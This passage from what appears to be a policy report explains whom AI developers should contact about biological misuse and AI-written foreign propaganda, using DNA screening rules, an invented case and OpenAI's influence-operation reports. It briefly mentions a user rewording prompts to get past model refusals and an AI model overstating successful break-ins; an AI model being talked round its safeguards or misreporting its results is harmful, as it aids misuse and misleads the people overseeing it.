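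#### The rules in 2026

In 2024, the White House turned the voluntary advice into a condition of federal research funding. Researchers with federal grants could buy only from companies that screened orders and reported suspicious ones to the FBI, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. President Trump's May 2025 order to revise the framework left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In September 2026, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies, was still telling readers of its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* to wait for the new framework.

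The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. NIST will test the screening services and standardise the timing of reports. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and DNA companies will report concerns they can't resolve. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

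The new screening policy still applies only to buyers with federal research money. Before the policy, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cited an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders went unscreened. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private buyers. NTI, which campaigns against biological and nuclear threats, wants lawmakers to combine the bills. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign companies may also adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

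*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. It also reports Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University's point that someone can make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. A developer therefore can't assume that a DNA company will catch a suspicious user later.

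A DNA company has a delivery address and can hold an order while it asks questions, but an AI developer may know little more than the user's email address, and its model may already have answered. The developer also sees far more innocent questions about disease than a DNA company sees dangerous orders, so it needs reviewers with biological training before it can use the same test.

### An invented case in three stages

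Suppose a developer's monitoring flags a user in Ohio who has asked for help with a dangerous pathogen over several evenings, rewording his questions each time the model refused. Nothing in his account suggests that he works in a laboratory.

| Stage | What the developer knows | Who leads | Who else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | He has asked for help and tried to get past the safeguards | FBI | CDC scientists, if the FBI asks them |
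| Materials or intent | He says he has obtained something, or whom he wants to hurt | FBI | Local police, public health laboratories |
| Possible exposure or outbreak | People may have come into contact with a pathogen | State and local health departments for the medical response, FBI for the crime | CDC and ASPR |

If the target is livestock or crops, the Department of Agriculture and state agriculture officials take the place of the health agencies.

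#### Suspicion

A reviewer trained in biology reads the conversations, looks for an innocent explanation, such as the user being a student or a hired tester, and checks whether the model gave any useful answers. The developer also looks for linked accounts. This should take only hours, because the reviewer has to decide whether the concern remains, not prove that the user is planning an attack.

If the concern remains, the developer calls the WMD coordinator at the FBI field office that covers the user's area. These agents know the local laboratories and health officials. They can bring in the FBI's WMD Directorate in Washington, which works with scientists from other agencies to assess how credible a threat is. If the developer doesn't know where the user lives or can't reach the coordinator at night, it should use the FBI's national tip line.

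The FBI can look for evidence the developer can't see. For example, a DNA synthesis company may have reported an order last month from the same man the developer is reporting. Neither company is likely to know about the other's report, but the FBI could connect the two.

The CDC would be of little use as the first contact, although the 2023 footnote names it for biological incidents. Its scientists could explain how dangerous the pathogen is. But nobody is ill, so there are no patients to test or contacts to trace, and the CDC can't get a warrant to search the man's home. It would have to pass the report to the FBI, which can ask the CDC for scientific advice.

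A developer usually has more time to consult the FBI before banning an account in a biological case than in a hacking case. The spies in Anthropic's case could steal and sort a database within hours, whereas preparing a pathogen generally takes much longer. Meanwhile, the developer can stop the model from answering the user's biology questions but leave the account open, so that the user doesn't learn that anyone has noticed.

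#### Materials or intent

If the man then writes that a package has arrived, or mentions people he wants to infect, the developer should call the FBI again at once, even if it reported him the day before. If someone is in immediate danger, it should also call the local police.

The FBI still leads, because the response involves finding the man, searching his home and securing whatever is there. Agents can send samples to the Laboratory Response Network, which the CDC set up with the FBI and public health laboratories to identify dangerous pathogens. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture also register the laboratories allowed to hold the most dangerous pathogens, so they can check whether the man works at one.

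If the package came from abroad, customs officers may also be involved. They can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The FBI would need to tell them which shipment to look for and what it might contain.

The developer should ask the FBI whether it has told Ohio's health department. Investigators may want to keep the case secret, but a health department that is told early can quietly prepare a laboratory and check its supply of medicines.

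#### Possible exposure or outbreak

The health agencies should take over the medical response as soon as people may have been exposed to the pathogen. Some diseases take days to cause symptoms, and treatment before then may prevent them. If the man writes that he has spilled or released something, the developer should call the FBI, the state health department and the CDC's 24-hour emergency operations centre.

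In the United States, the states hold most public health powers. In Ohio, state and local health officials would test patients, trace their contacts and decide whether to quarantine anyone. The CDC would support them with specialists and laboratory tests. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) would help hospitals cope and could send medicines from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's emergency medical supply.

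Early symptoms of a rare disease can look like flu, so a doctor may not think to test for it. The developer could use its logs to tell the health department which disease the man asked about and which places he mentioned, so that doctors in those places know what to look for.

The FBI would continue its investigation, often alongside health officials. The two agencies have trained their staff to interview patients together, since where a patient has been may reveal both the source of an infection and the scene of a crime. They may disagree about publicity, because the FBI might want to keep evidence secret while the health department wants to warn people. The warning should come first if people can still avoid the pathogen.

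#### Animals and plants

If the man had asked about a cattle disease instead, the developer would still call the FBI first while the threat was only suspected. Once animals might be infected, the developer should also contact the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service and the state veterinarian, who can test the herd and stop farmers from moving it. The Inspection Service handles plant diseases too. If the disease could also infect people, the developer would need to call the health department.

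### What to leave out of a report

A report about a biological threat can itself be dangerous. If the model gave a useful answer before the filter stopped it, the transcript contains the instructions the user wanted. Anyone who receives a copy could leak or use it, and an outsider might intercept it.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list leaks of this kind among the main problems with reporting to governments. They would send information only to recipients with good security, relevant expertise and the power to act. To address the problem, they propose giving different recipients different information, which they call "differential disclosure". Developers could tell only some government agencies about the most dangerous capabilities.

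Their list for biology reserves four things for government:

- the biological data used to train the model
- the methods used to improve its biological abilities
- evaluations of its general scientific skills, such as designing experiments
- its intended users and how the developer plans to release it

Other participating developers and independent experts would also receive the results of tests for dangerous biological abilities and records of users who broke the rules. Kolt and colleagues chose what to reserve for government largely to protect trade secrets, but a test result that shows in detail how a model could help make a weapon may be more dangerous than a list of the model's training papers. In a live case, a developer should be stricter and give each recipient only the information it needs for its role.

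| Recipient | What it needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | The user's identity as far as known, the dates, his apparent aims and whether the model helped him, then the transcript by a secure route | Details of other users |
| Health department | The suspected disease, possible places and times of exposure | The model's instructions |
| Other developers | How the user tried to get past the safeguards | His biological questions and the answers |
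| The public | That an incident happened and what people should do | Anything that would help someone repeat it |

The developer should leave technical details out of its first call to the FBI. It can describe the concern in general terms and ask how to send the transcript. It also has to keep an unedited original under tight control, since investigators may need it as evidence.

Secure communication with the government is easier to arrange before an emergency. Few people at an AI company hold the clearances needed to discuss secret information about biological weapons, and the developer may not have a secure connection to the FBI. Anthropic has already worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on safeguards against nuclear misuse, and a biological partnership could begin in much the same way.

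### The United Kingdom and other countries

If the user were in Britain, the developer should contact Counter Terrorism Policing, the police network that investigates terrorism with MI5, the domestic intelligence service. The developer should ring 999, the emergency number, if anyone is in immediate danger. The UK Health Security Agency would lead the public health response in England, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own public health bodies. The Animal and Plant Health Agency deals with most outbreaks in livestock. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for biological dangers and could advise on how the developer's model had helped the user, but it doesn't investigate crimes.

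Governments warn each other about dangerous outbreaks through the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, each country has an office that handles these warnings. A country must assess a serious event within 48 hours and, if the event could become an international emergency, notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Developers have no formal role in this process. The WHO can receive information from other sources and ask the country to confirm it, but it has no police powers.

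The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so a warning to the CDC is less certain to reach other countries quickly. If the user's messages suggest that he has released a pathogen abroad, the developer should contact the police and the health agency in that country directly, and tell the FBI that it has done so.

### American offices cut or moved since 2025

Several of the federal offices that would help in an outbreak have shrunk or faced reorganisation since President Trump returned to office:

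- **CDC.** In March 2025, HHS announced that the agency would lose about 2,400 staff. About 1,300 more received dismissal notices during the autumn shutdown, though the agency withdrew roughly half of these within days, and the law that ended the shutdown reversed the rest, at least temporarily.
- **ASPR.** The same announcement in March 2025 said that ASPR would move into the CDC. ASPR still had its own website in September 2026, so a developer should check which office answers its emergency calls. In August 2025, HHS also began winding down 22 vaccine projects at ASPR's research arm, worth almost $500 million.
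- **The White House pandemic office.** Congress created this office in 2022 to coordinate the response to pandemics, but the administration left it largely empty in 2025. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned that July.
- **The DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office.** This office runs BioWatch, which tests the air in major cities for dangerous pathogens. The administration's 2026 budget proposed closing the office and dividing its work among other parts of DHS.
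- **USAID.** The government closed its foreign aid agency in July 2025 and ended much of the agency's work on detecting outbreaks abroad.

These changes matter less for the first call than for the response to an exposure, since none of these offices would investigate the man in Ohio. During that response, the CDC may have fewer specialists to send, and state officials may not know who coordinates the federal effort. The same cuts could also affect state health departments, which get much of their emergency money from the CDC and ASPR.

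A developer should ask the FBI's WMD coordinator for the current after-hours numbers of the state health department and the CDC, and call each one occasionally to check that someone still answers.

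## Who would respond to AI-produced propaganda

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. A developer that finds a foreign operation targeting Americans should tell the FBI and the social media companies that carry the posts. Several other federal offices used to deal with foreign propaganda, but most had closed or shrunk by the end of 2025, largely because critics accused them of censoring Americans. Most political writing is legal, even when it is false or written by AI, so a developer also has to decide whether to report it to a government at all.

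### An Iranian campaign in the 2024 election

In August 2024, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that Microsoft had described a week earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) explains that the operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites that posed as news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. They also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Some comments attacked Kamala Harris and others attacked Donald Trump. The accounts also posted about fashion and beauty, perhaps to look as if they belonged to ordinary people.

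Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media. It placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Category 1 covers posts that stay on one platform, and Category 6 covers campaigns that provoke a change of policy or a call to violence. Ben Nimmo created the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020 and later joined OpenAI, so the company grades its own discoveries on a scale that one of its investigators devised. Outsiders can still check many of the grades, which depend on public events such as a politician repeating the story.

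OpenAI said it had shared what it knew with "government, campaign, and industry stakeholders", but didn't name any of them. The only publicly known result came from the industry contacts. After OpenAI shared its information, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024). Piecing all this together required both Meta's knowledge of the old network and OpenAI's ability to see the same users writing for the websites and the social media accounts.

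The government has not disclosed what it did with the information OpenAI shared. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and CISA jointly accused Iran of hacking Trump's campaign and trying to influence the election, but there is no public sign that OpenAI's information contributed to that statement. Telling the campaigns was sensible because a campaign can warn its supporters about fake accounts without needing permission.

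The ban didn't end Storm-2035. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes how the company banned the operation again after users writing in Persian generated more comments for accounts that posed as residents of the countries they were trying to influence. Governments have powers that AI developers lack. In July 2024, the Justice Department seized two internet domains behind a Russian bot farm that used AI to invent social media users, and it searched 968 accounts on X.

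### Fake journalists and a fake think tank

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two operations that reached much further. OpenAI called the Iranian one Bogus Bylines and the Russian one Dark Clark.

| | Storm-2035 | Bogus Bylines | Dark Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Iran | Iran | Russia |
| Main use of ChatGPT | Articles for its own fake news sites, and comments | Polishing articles and pitching them to real outlets | Internal reports to superiors, and some fake documents |
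| Breakout Scale | Low Category 2 | Category 4 for articles, Category 2 for comments | Category 5 |
| Whom OpenAI says it told | Government, campaigns and industry | Relevant authorities | Relevant authorities |

Bogus Bylines resembles Storm-2035 more closely. Both operations wrote articles and comments, but Bogus Bylines offered its articles to established publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 of them. The comments did as badly as Storm-2035's in 2024, mostly drawing likes and replies in single or double digits.

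Dark Clark went further, although its operators mainly used ChatGPT for office work. They ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently believed the job was real, and much of what the centre published was the employees' original research (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). In their reports, the operators also claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country (KJZZ,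 *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

Some of the other claims may be empty boasts, since the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. When a developer reports such a campaign, it should separate what it has confirmed from what the operators told their bosses, just as it would separate confirmed break-ins from an AI model's claims of success.

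OpenAI said it had shared information about both operations with "relevant authorities", according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* also mentions authorities without naming any. The useful recipients would have been quite different in each case:

- **Dark Clark.** The real education authority in Peru could have told schools to ignore the false instructions. Polish and Ukrainian officials could have explained where the event came from before it caused a quarrel between their countries.
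- **Bogus Bylines.** Only the publishers could remove the articles or add a warning. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a company for hire but couldn't identify it, so an intelligence agency could have helped to find out who was paying.

OpenAI's other 2026 reports are even less informative about government contacts. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website claimed well-known scholars as members. Of 36 articles sampled from the site, 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) puts the campaign in low Category 3 but mentions no report to any authority. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two Chinese campaigns that drew little genuine engagement, and presents publication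 as OpenAI's way of helping governments. OpenAI may contact governments only about larger campaigns, or it may not always mention doing so. Storm-2035 was small too, though a presidential election was approaching.

### The American offices that closed or shrank

In the summer of 2024, a developer could have reported Iranian propaganda to at least four federal bodies. By the end of 2025, only parts of those bodies remained.

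| Office | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| DHS Disinformation Governance Board | Was meant to coordinate the department's own work on disinformation | DHS announced it in April 2022, paused it in May and abolished it in August |
| CISA's election work | Helped election offices with security and corrected false claims about how voting works | CISA put staff on leave in February 2025 and stopped funding the sharing centre for election offices |
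| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned technology companies about them | The FBI set it up in 2017, and Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025 |
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Tracked and answered foreign propaganda abroad | It closed in December 2024 when its legal authority ran out, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025 |
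| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined what the intelligence agencies knew about foreign influence | It opened in 2022, and ODNI announced in August 2025 that other offices would take over its core functions |

The 2023 footnote suggesting DHS as a contact for propaganda was already doubtful when it appeared, because the department had abolished its only board for the subject a year earlier. CISA, part of DHS, was still doing election work then but had stopped passing complaints about posts to social media companies.

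The intelligence centre has a partial replacement. Congress had made the centre the main organisation for analysing intelligence on "foreign malign influence", meaning hostile efforts by or for a foreign government to sway American opinion or policy (DeVine, *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC)*). Before it existed, an official called the election threats executive managed the intelligence agencies' work on elections, and the government has more or less returned to that arrangement. In May 2026, two officials took on the role jointly, one from the National Intelligence Council and one from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (Edwards 2026, *ODNI Names Dave Mastro, James Cangialosi to Election Threats Executive Role*). ODNI had chosen these two bodies to take over most of the centre's work. The executive's role is narrower than the centre's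 because it is limited to elections. The centre also covered attempts to influence any government policy, so it would have handled a Chinese campaign about tariffs or data centres even in a year without an election.

Officials cited money as one reason for the closures. Bondi wrote that she wanted to free resources for more urgent work, and ODNI called its centre redundant. Both also accused the offices of political abuse, and Rubio said his department had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans.

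### The case against the offices

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed the order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. In it, he accused the previous administration of pressing social media companies to suppress Americans' speech in the name of fighting misinformation. The order forbids federal employees to take part in, or spend public money on, anything that would unconstitutionally restrict an American citizen's speech. It also directs the attorney general to investigate what agencies had done over the previous four years.

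The argument behind the order is that social media companies depend on the government for favourable laws, merger approvals and much else, so they may take an official's polite request to remove a post as a threat. If a company deletes the post, the author gets no hearing and probably never learns that an official was involved. The Supreme Court has long held that officials may not threaten a middleman to suppress speech they couldn't ban themselves, and it unanimously reaffirmed this in 2024 in *NRA v. Vullo*.

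Officials are also often wrong about what is false, and their mistakes are hardest to correct when nobody is allowed to dispute them. During the pandemic, Facebook removed claims that the coronavirus was man-made, then stopped in 2021 as the question of its origin became more open. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, later said the White House had pressed the company to remove pandemic material, including jokes.

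Limiting an office to foreign propaganda doesn't necessarily keep it from affecting domestic speech. In 2020, the FBI warned technology companies that Russia might steal and leak documents before the election. When the *New York Post* published material from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, Twitter blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread. The laptop was real, and the FBI had held it since the previous December. The warning about Russia had helped to suppress an accurate American newspaper story three weeks before the vote. The State Department's centre, which was supposed to work abroad, gave a grant to a British group that also rated American news sites as risky for advertisers. The department said the money was for work overseas.

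Critics could also point to Storm-2035 and argue that if most foreign posts reach almost nobody, an office that watches for them does the public little good but still puts Americans' speech at risk.

#### What the Supreme Court decided

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) was the main legal test of these complaints. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued officials at the White House, the FBI, CISA and other agencies over their contact with the platforms about the pandemic and elections. In 2023 a federal judge sided with the plaintiffs and ordered the officials to stop much of it. An appeals court then narrowed the order.

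The Supreme Court threw the order out by six votes to three, but only because the plaintiffs had no standing to ask for it. They hadn't shown that particular officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such material and had begun doing so before many of the contacts. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook.

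The majority didn't rule on whether anybody had violated the Constitution, so nobody can claim that the court approved of what the offices did or that it found censorship. Officials still have to guess when a request becomes a threat.

### Saying who is speaking

The best answer to the critics is that officials can warn a platform about a covert foreign campaign without judging whether any post is true. If the FBI tells X that people in Tehran run a dozen accounts whose owners claim to live in Ohio, it is correcting a lie about who runs them. X can check the claim against its own records and decide for itself. In the pandemic disputes, by contrast, officials objected to what Americans were saying under their own names.

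American law supports the distinction to some extent. Foreigners abroad generally can't invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech, but Americans have a right to read foreign propaganda. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office before it would deliver communist publications from abroad. Telling readers where a campaign comes from respects that right better than quietly removing the campaign.

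The laptop story is the hardest case for this answer. The FBI said it never told the companies that the story was Russian, but its general warnings left them ready to assume so. To avoid this, an agency should name the specific accounts, give its evidence and ask the companies for nothing. It should also correct any company that draws the wrong conclusion. Closing the FBI's task force prevented another vague warning, but it also ended the specific ones.

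The case for some public capacity is also stronger after October 2026, because the Dark Clark campaign drew politicians in several countries into commenting publicly. A campaign that reached only its own accounts would be easy to ignore. An office familiar with both Peru and Russian methods might have seen the connection earlier.

A developer's report carries less risk than an official's request to a platform, because the developer is giving the government information and nobody is asking the platform to delete anything. The main risk is to privacy, since a conversation with ChatGPT, unlike a public social media post, may contain a draft that its author never showed to anyone. The developer should therefore send the published posts, the websites and the technical evidence linking them, and let investigators obtain a court order if they need the conversations.

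The January 2025 order does not forbid the FBI from accepting such a report. After what happened to the task force, though, an official may still be reluctant to pass it to a social media company, so the developer should send it to the company directly.

### Who remains in the United States

The FBI still investigates foreign spies and covert foreign agents, even without the task force. Bondi's memo also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agents law only in cases resembling traditional espionage. If a developer reports an American writer working for a foreign government, prosecutors might therefore not bring charges, but the FBI could still use the information.

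| What the developer has found | First government contact | What that office can do |
|---|---|---|
| A covert foreign campaign aimed at Americans | FBI counterintelligence staff at the nearest field office | Trace the operators, warn targets and seek court orders against their websites |
| False instructions about when, where or how to vote | State and local election officials, then the FBI | Publish the right instructions, and investigate an attempt to stop people voting |
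| A fake candidate or charity asking for money | FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and the state attorney general | Try to freeze payments and investigate the fraud |
| Automated calls with a cloned voice | State attorney general and the Federal Communications Commission | Trace the calls and fine the caller |
| Stolen documents used in propaganda | FBI and CISA | Investigate the theft and help to secure the victim's systems |

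No single office can handle all AI-produced propaganda, as the calls to voters before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024 show. An AI copy of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. A jury later acquitted him of the state's criminal charges. An office for foreign influence would have had no role, because Kramer was an American working in the United States.

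During an election, the FBI can pass information about foreign campaigns to the election threats executive. The intelligence agencies told congressional staff in 2026 that they would keep their existing procedure for deciding whom to notify about foreign interference. That procedure may not lead to a public warning. In October, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees said that Russia was running a misinformation campaign against their party's candidates, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. Their information came from a classified briefing they had requested, so they couldn't tell voters what the false claims were.

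In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered military intelligence and cyber units to make protecting the election a priority, according to UA.News' *US elections 2026* (2026), which relays a Fox News report. The Pentagon wouldn't say what had changed as a result. The NSA could help identify a foreign operator, but neither it nor the rest of the military is the place to send a complaint about posts.

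Because the official warning may stay secret or come late, a developer should also tell the targets and publish its findings once doing so won't harm an investigation. If the campaign attacks a candidate, the developer should tell that candidate directly, whichever party controls the government.

### Bodies in other countries

France, Sweden and the EU still have offices whose main work is countering foreign influence. None seems to offer AI developers a public reporting form like CISA's, so a company would have to write to the office and ask what information it can receive.

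| Body | Its job | What a developer could usefully send |
|---|---|---|
| Viginum, France | Detects and exposes foreign digital interference | Links to public posts and websites, with signs of automation and foreign control |
| Psychological Defence Agency, Sweden | Analyses and counters foreign influence aimed at Sweden | The false story, its Swedish targets and the evidence that it comes from abroad |
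| European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service | Tracks foreign information manipulation and coordinates responses to it | Domain names, accounts and methods seen in several countries |

Viginum, which opened in 2021, is part of the secretariat that advises the French prime minister on defence and national security. Under its fairly narrow legal test, a campaign must threaten the nation's fundamental interests, make plainly false or misleading claims, spread by artificial or coordinated means, and involve a foreign actor. Viginum studies public material and often publishes what it finds, so a developer should send it public links first and ask before sending anything from a private conversation. Viginum can't order a platform to remove a post, but it can support the French media regulator and election authorities.

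The Swedish agency, founded in 2022, also deals only with foreign influence, not domestic debate. It trains and advises companies as well as public bodies, so a developer could get to know its staff without having an incident to report. It would refer suspected crimes to the police or the security service.

The EU's diplomatic service runs a Rapid Alert System through which member states and EU institutions warn each other. Companies can't post to it, but the service could share a developer's evidence there. The service also describes operations in a standard vocabulary, which makes it easier to compare campaigns in different countries. If only one country is affected, the developer should write to that country's office first and copy the diplomatic service. The AI Office supervises the developer and doesn't analyse Russian propaganda, so it isn't a substitute.

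In Britain, the National Security Online Information Team looks for false information that threatens national security and may alert platforms to posts that break their rules. Counter Terrorism Policing investigates the crime of foreign interference. In 2023, the campaign group Big Brother Watch found that the information team's predecessor had collected posts in which British politicians and academics criticised the government's pandemic policy. The government denied monitoring individuals. A developer writing to the information team should leave British critics of the government out of the report, even if a foreign account has repeated what they said.

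### When a developer has grounds to call

A developer should contact a government about speech only if it has evidence of a covert foreign operation, a crime or a danger to someone's safety, and only if it would send the same report if the posts argued the opposite. The evidence has to be about conduct, such as using a false identity, taking foreign money or giving the wrong polling date. It isn't enough that a post is untrue, offensive or written by AI.

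"Foreign" here means that a government or organisation abroad directs the campaign. An Iranian student in Texas who asks a chatbot to improve an essay criticising American policy isn't running an operation, and neither is someone in Tehran who posts under her own name. Internet addresses are weak evidence by themselves because anyone can route a connection through another country.

#### A foreign covert network

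Storm-2035 passes this test easily. Iranians ran websites that posed as news outlets and accounts that posed as Americans. They attacked both candidates, so the evidence didn't depend on whose side they were on. OpenAI had grounds to tell the FBI, even though the audience was tiny. The size of the audience should determine how quickly a developer reports an operation and how many people it tells. A Category 2 operation justifies a written report that week, while a forged instruction to schools justifies a telephone call the same day.

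The Chinese campaign about data centres is a harder case because OpenAI needs data centres and so has a commercial interest in making opposition to them look foreign. The campaign's operators posed as Americans and complained that AI was raising household electricity bills. OpenAI did acknowledge that the campaign exploited existing public concerns. It would still have had grounds to report the false accounts, but any report should have left out the real Americans who make the same complaint. A colleague with no stake in the subject could check such a report before the company sends it.

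#### A domestic campaign

Suppose an American consultant uses a model to write 5,000 comments from imaginary residents who object to higher water charges. The comments are deceptive and may break the developer's rules, so the developer can ban him and tell the social media company about the fake accounts. It shouldn't report him to the FBI, because the opinion is legal and an official who received the report would learn mainly which Americans oppose the charges.

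If the consultant then writes messages telling opponents that the vote has moved to Wednesday, the developer should contact the local election office at once. The office can announce the correct day without asking anyone to delete anything. The developer should also tell the FBI, because deliberately deceiving people to keep them from voting can be a federal crime. If the developer finds that a foreign government is paying the consultant, it should report the payment and the evidence that the government is directing him, again without listing everyone who agreed with him.

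#### A lone satirist

A hoax in June 2024 shows how a joke could end up in a report to the government. An X account posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian-speaking user had run out of credits while generating support for Trump. The post went viral as apparent proof of a Russian bot. OpenAI found that its models couldn't have produced the message, although they had generated earlier posts for the account. It also found that the activity probably came from the United States, and it banned the person's OpenAI account.

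If OpenAI had called the FBI as soon as the post spread, it would have reported an American prankster as a Russian agent. The only evidence of Russian involvement was the text of the joke. The company could enforce its own rules, but it had no grounds to give the user's name to the government.

False voting instructions are harder to judge when they may be a joke. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted fake advertisements telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined a conspiracy. The courts took more than two years to settle that case, so a developer's night staff can't be expected to know whether such a post is a crime. They can send the image to the election office and say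 that some voters may believe it. The office doesn't need the author's name to tell voters that they can't vote by text.

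## Arranging government contacts before an incident

The leading AI developers already have several agreements with governments, but nearly all of these agreements are about testing models. They give a developer contacts who understand its model, but not contacts who can warn a water utility at night. To reach those people, a developer needs a contact table in its response plan that lists whom to call for each kind of incident. It also has to check that the people listed will answer, and settle beforehand how much it may tell them about a user.

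### What the existing agreements cover

CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, has testing agreements with five developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024 and cover research, testing and evaluation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that they allow tests before and after release, and that developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none. In a control incident, CAISI staff may therefore already know how the model behaves without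 its safeguards.

OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reproduces a NIST press release that describes CAISI as industry's designated contact in the government. That description could mislead someone writing a response plan, because the role covers testing and joint research, not emergencies.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Published emergency contact |
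|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements with five developers | Testing and research | None |
| UK AI Security Institute's agreements | Testing and research | None |
| Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration | Testing and filtering for nuclear weapons knowledge | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Sharing flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities among six companies | None with a government |
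| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Joint planning and voluntary reports of cyberattacks | A shared address, and a contact for each member |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | None |

Some of these arrangements may include private phone numbers. But OpenAI had a CAISI agreement throughout the summer of 2026, and its account of its first response to the Hugging Face intrusion mentions no public agency.

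In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, so they had to find a way to work together on dangerous information. A developer with a partner like this could ask it to add one page to their agreement, listing two contacts on each side, an after-hours phone number and the agencies to which the partner would forward a report.

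The accord requires an internal team to check that controls and monitoring work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies could also make this team responsible for keeping the contact table up to date.

#### The companies' own safety frameworks

Developers' published safety frameworks mostly cover what a model can do, so their notification clauses apply when a model becomes more dangerous, not when someone attacks a waterworks. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has the broadest clause. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with appropriate authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to notify a relevant US government body when a model needed stronger protections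 than the company's basic standard. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 concentrates on testing, safeguards and publication. Companies revise these documents often, so a partner agency should ask for the current version and the response plan behind it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a slightly older comparison, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI told the institute it was still improving its protocols for AI safety incidents. The institute also found it unclear how companies were using the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. In May 2026 the Forum answered that a year of sharing had led to concrete security improvements at its members, but gave no examples.

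#### Sharing with competitors

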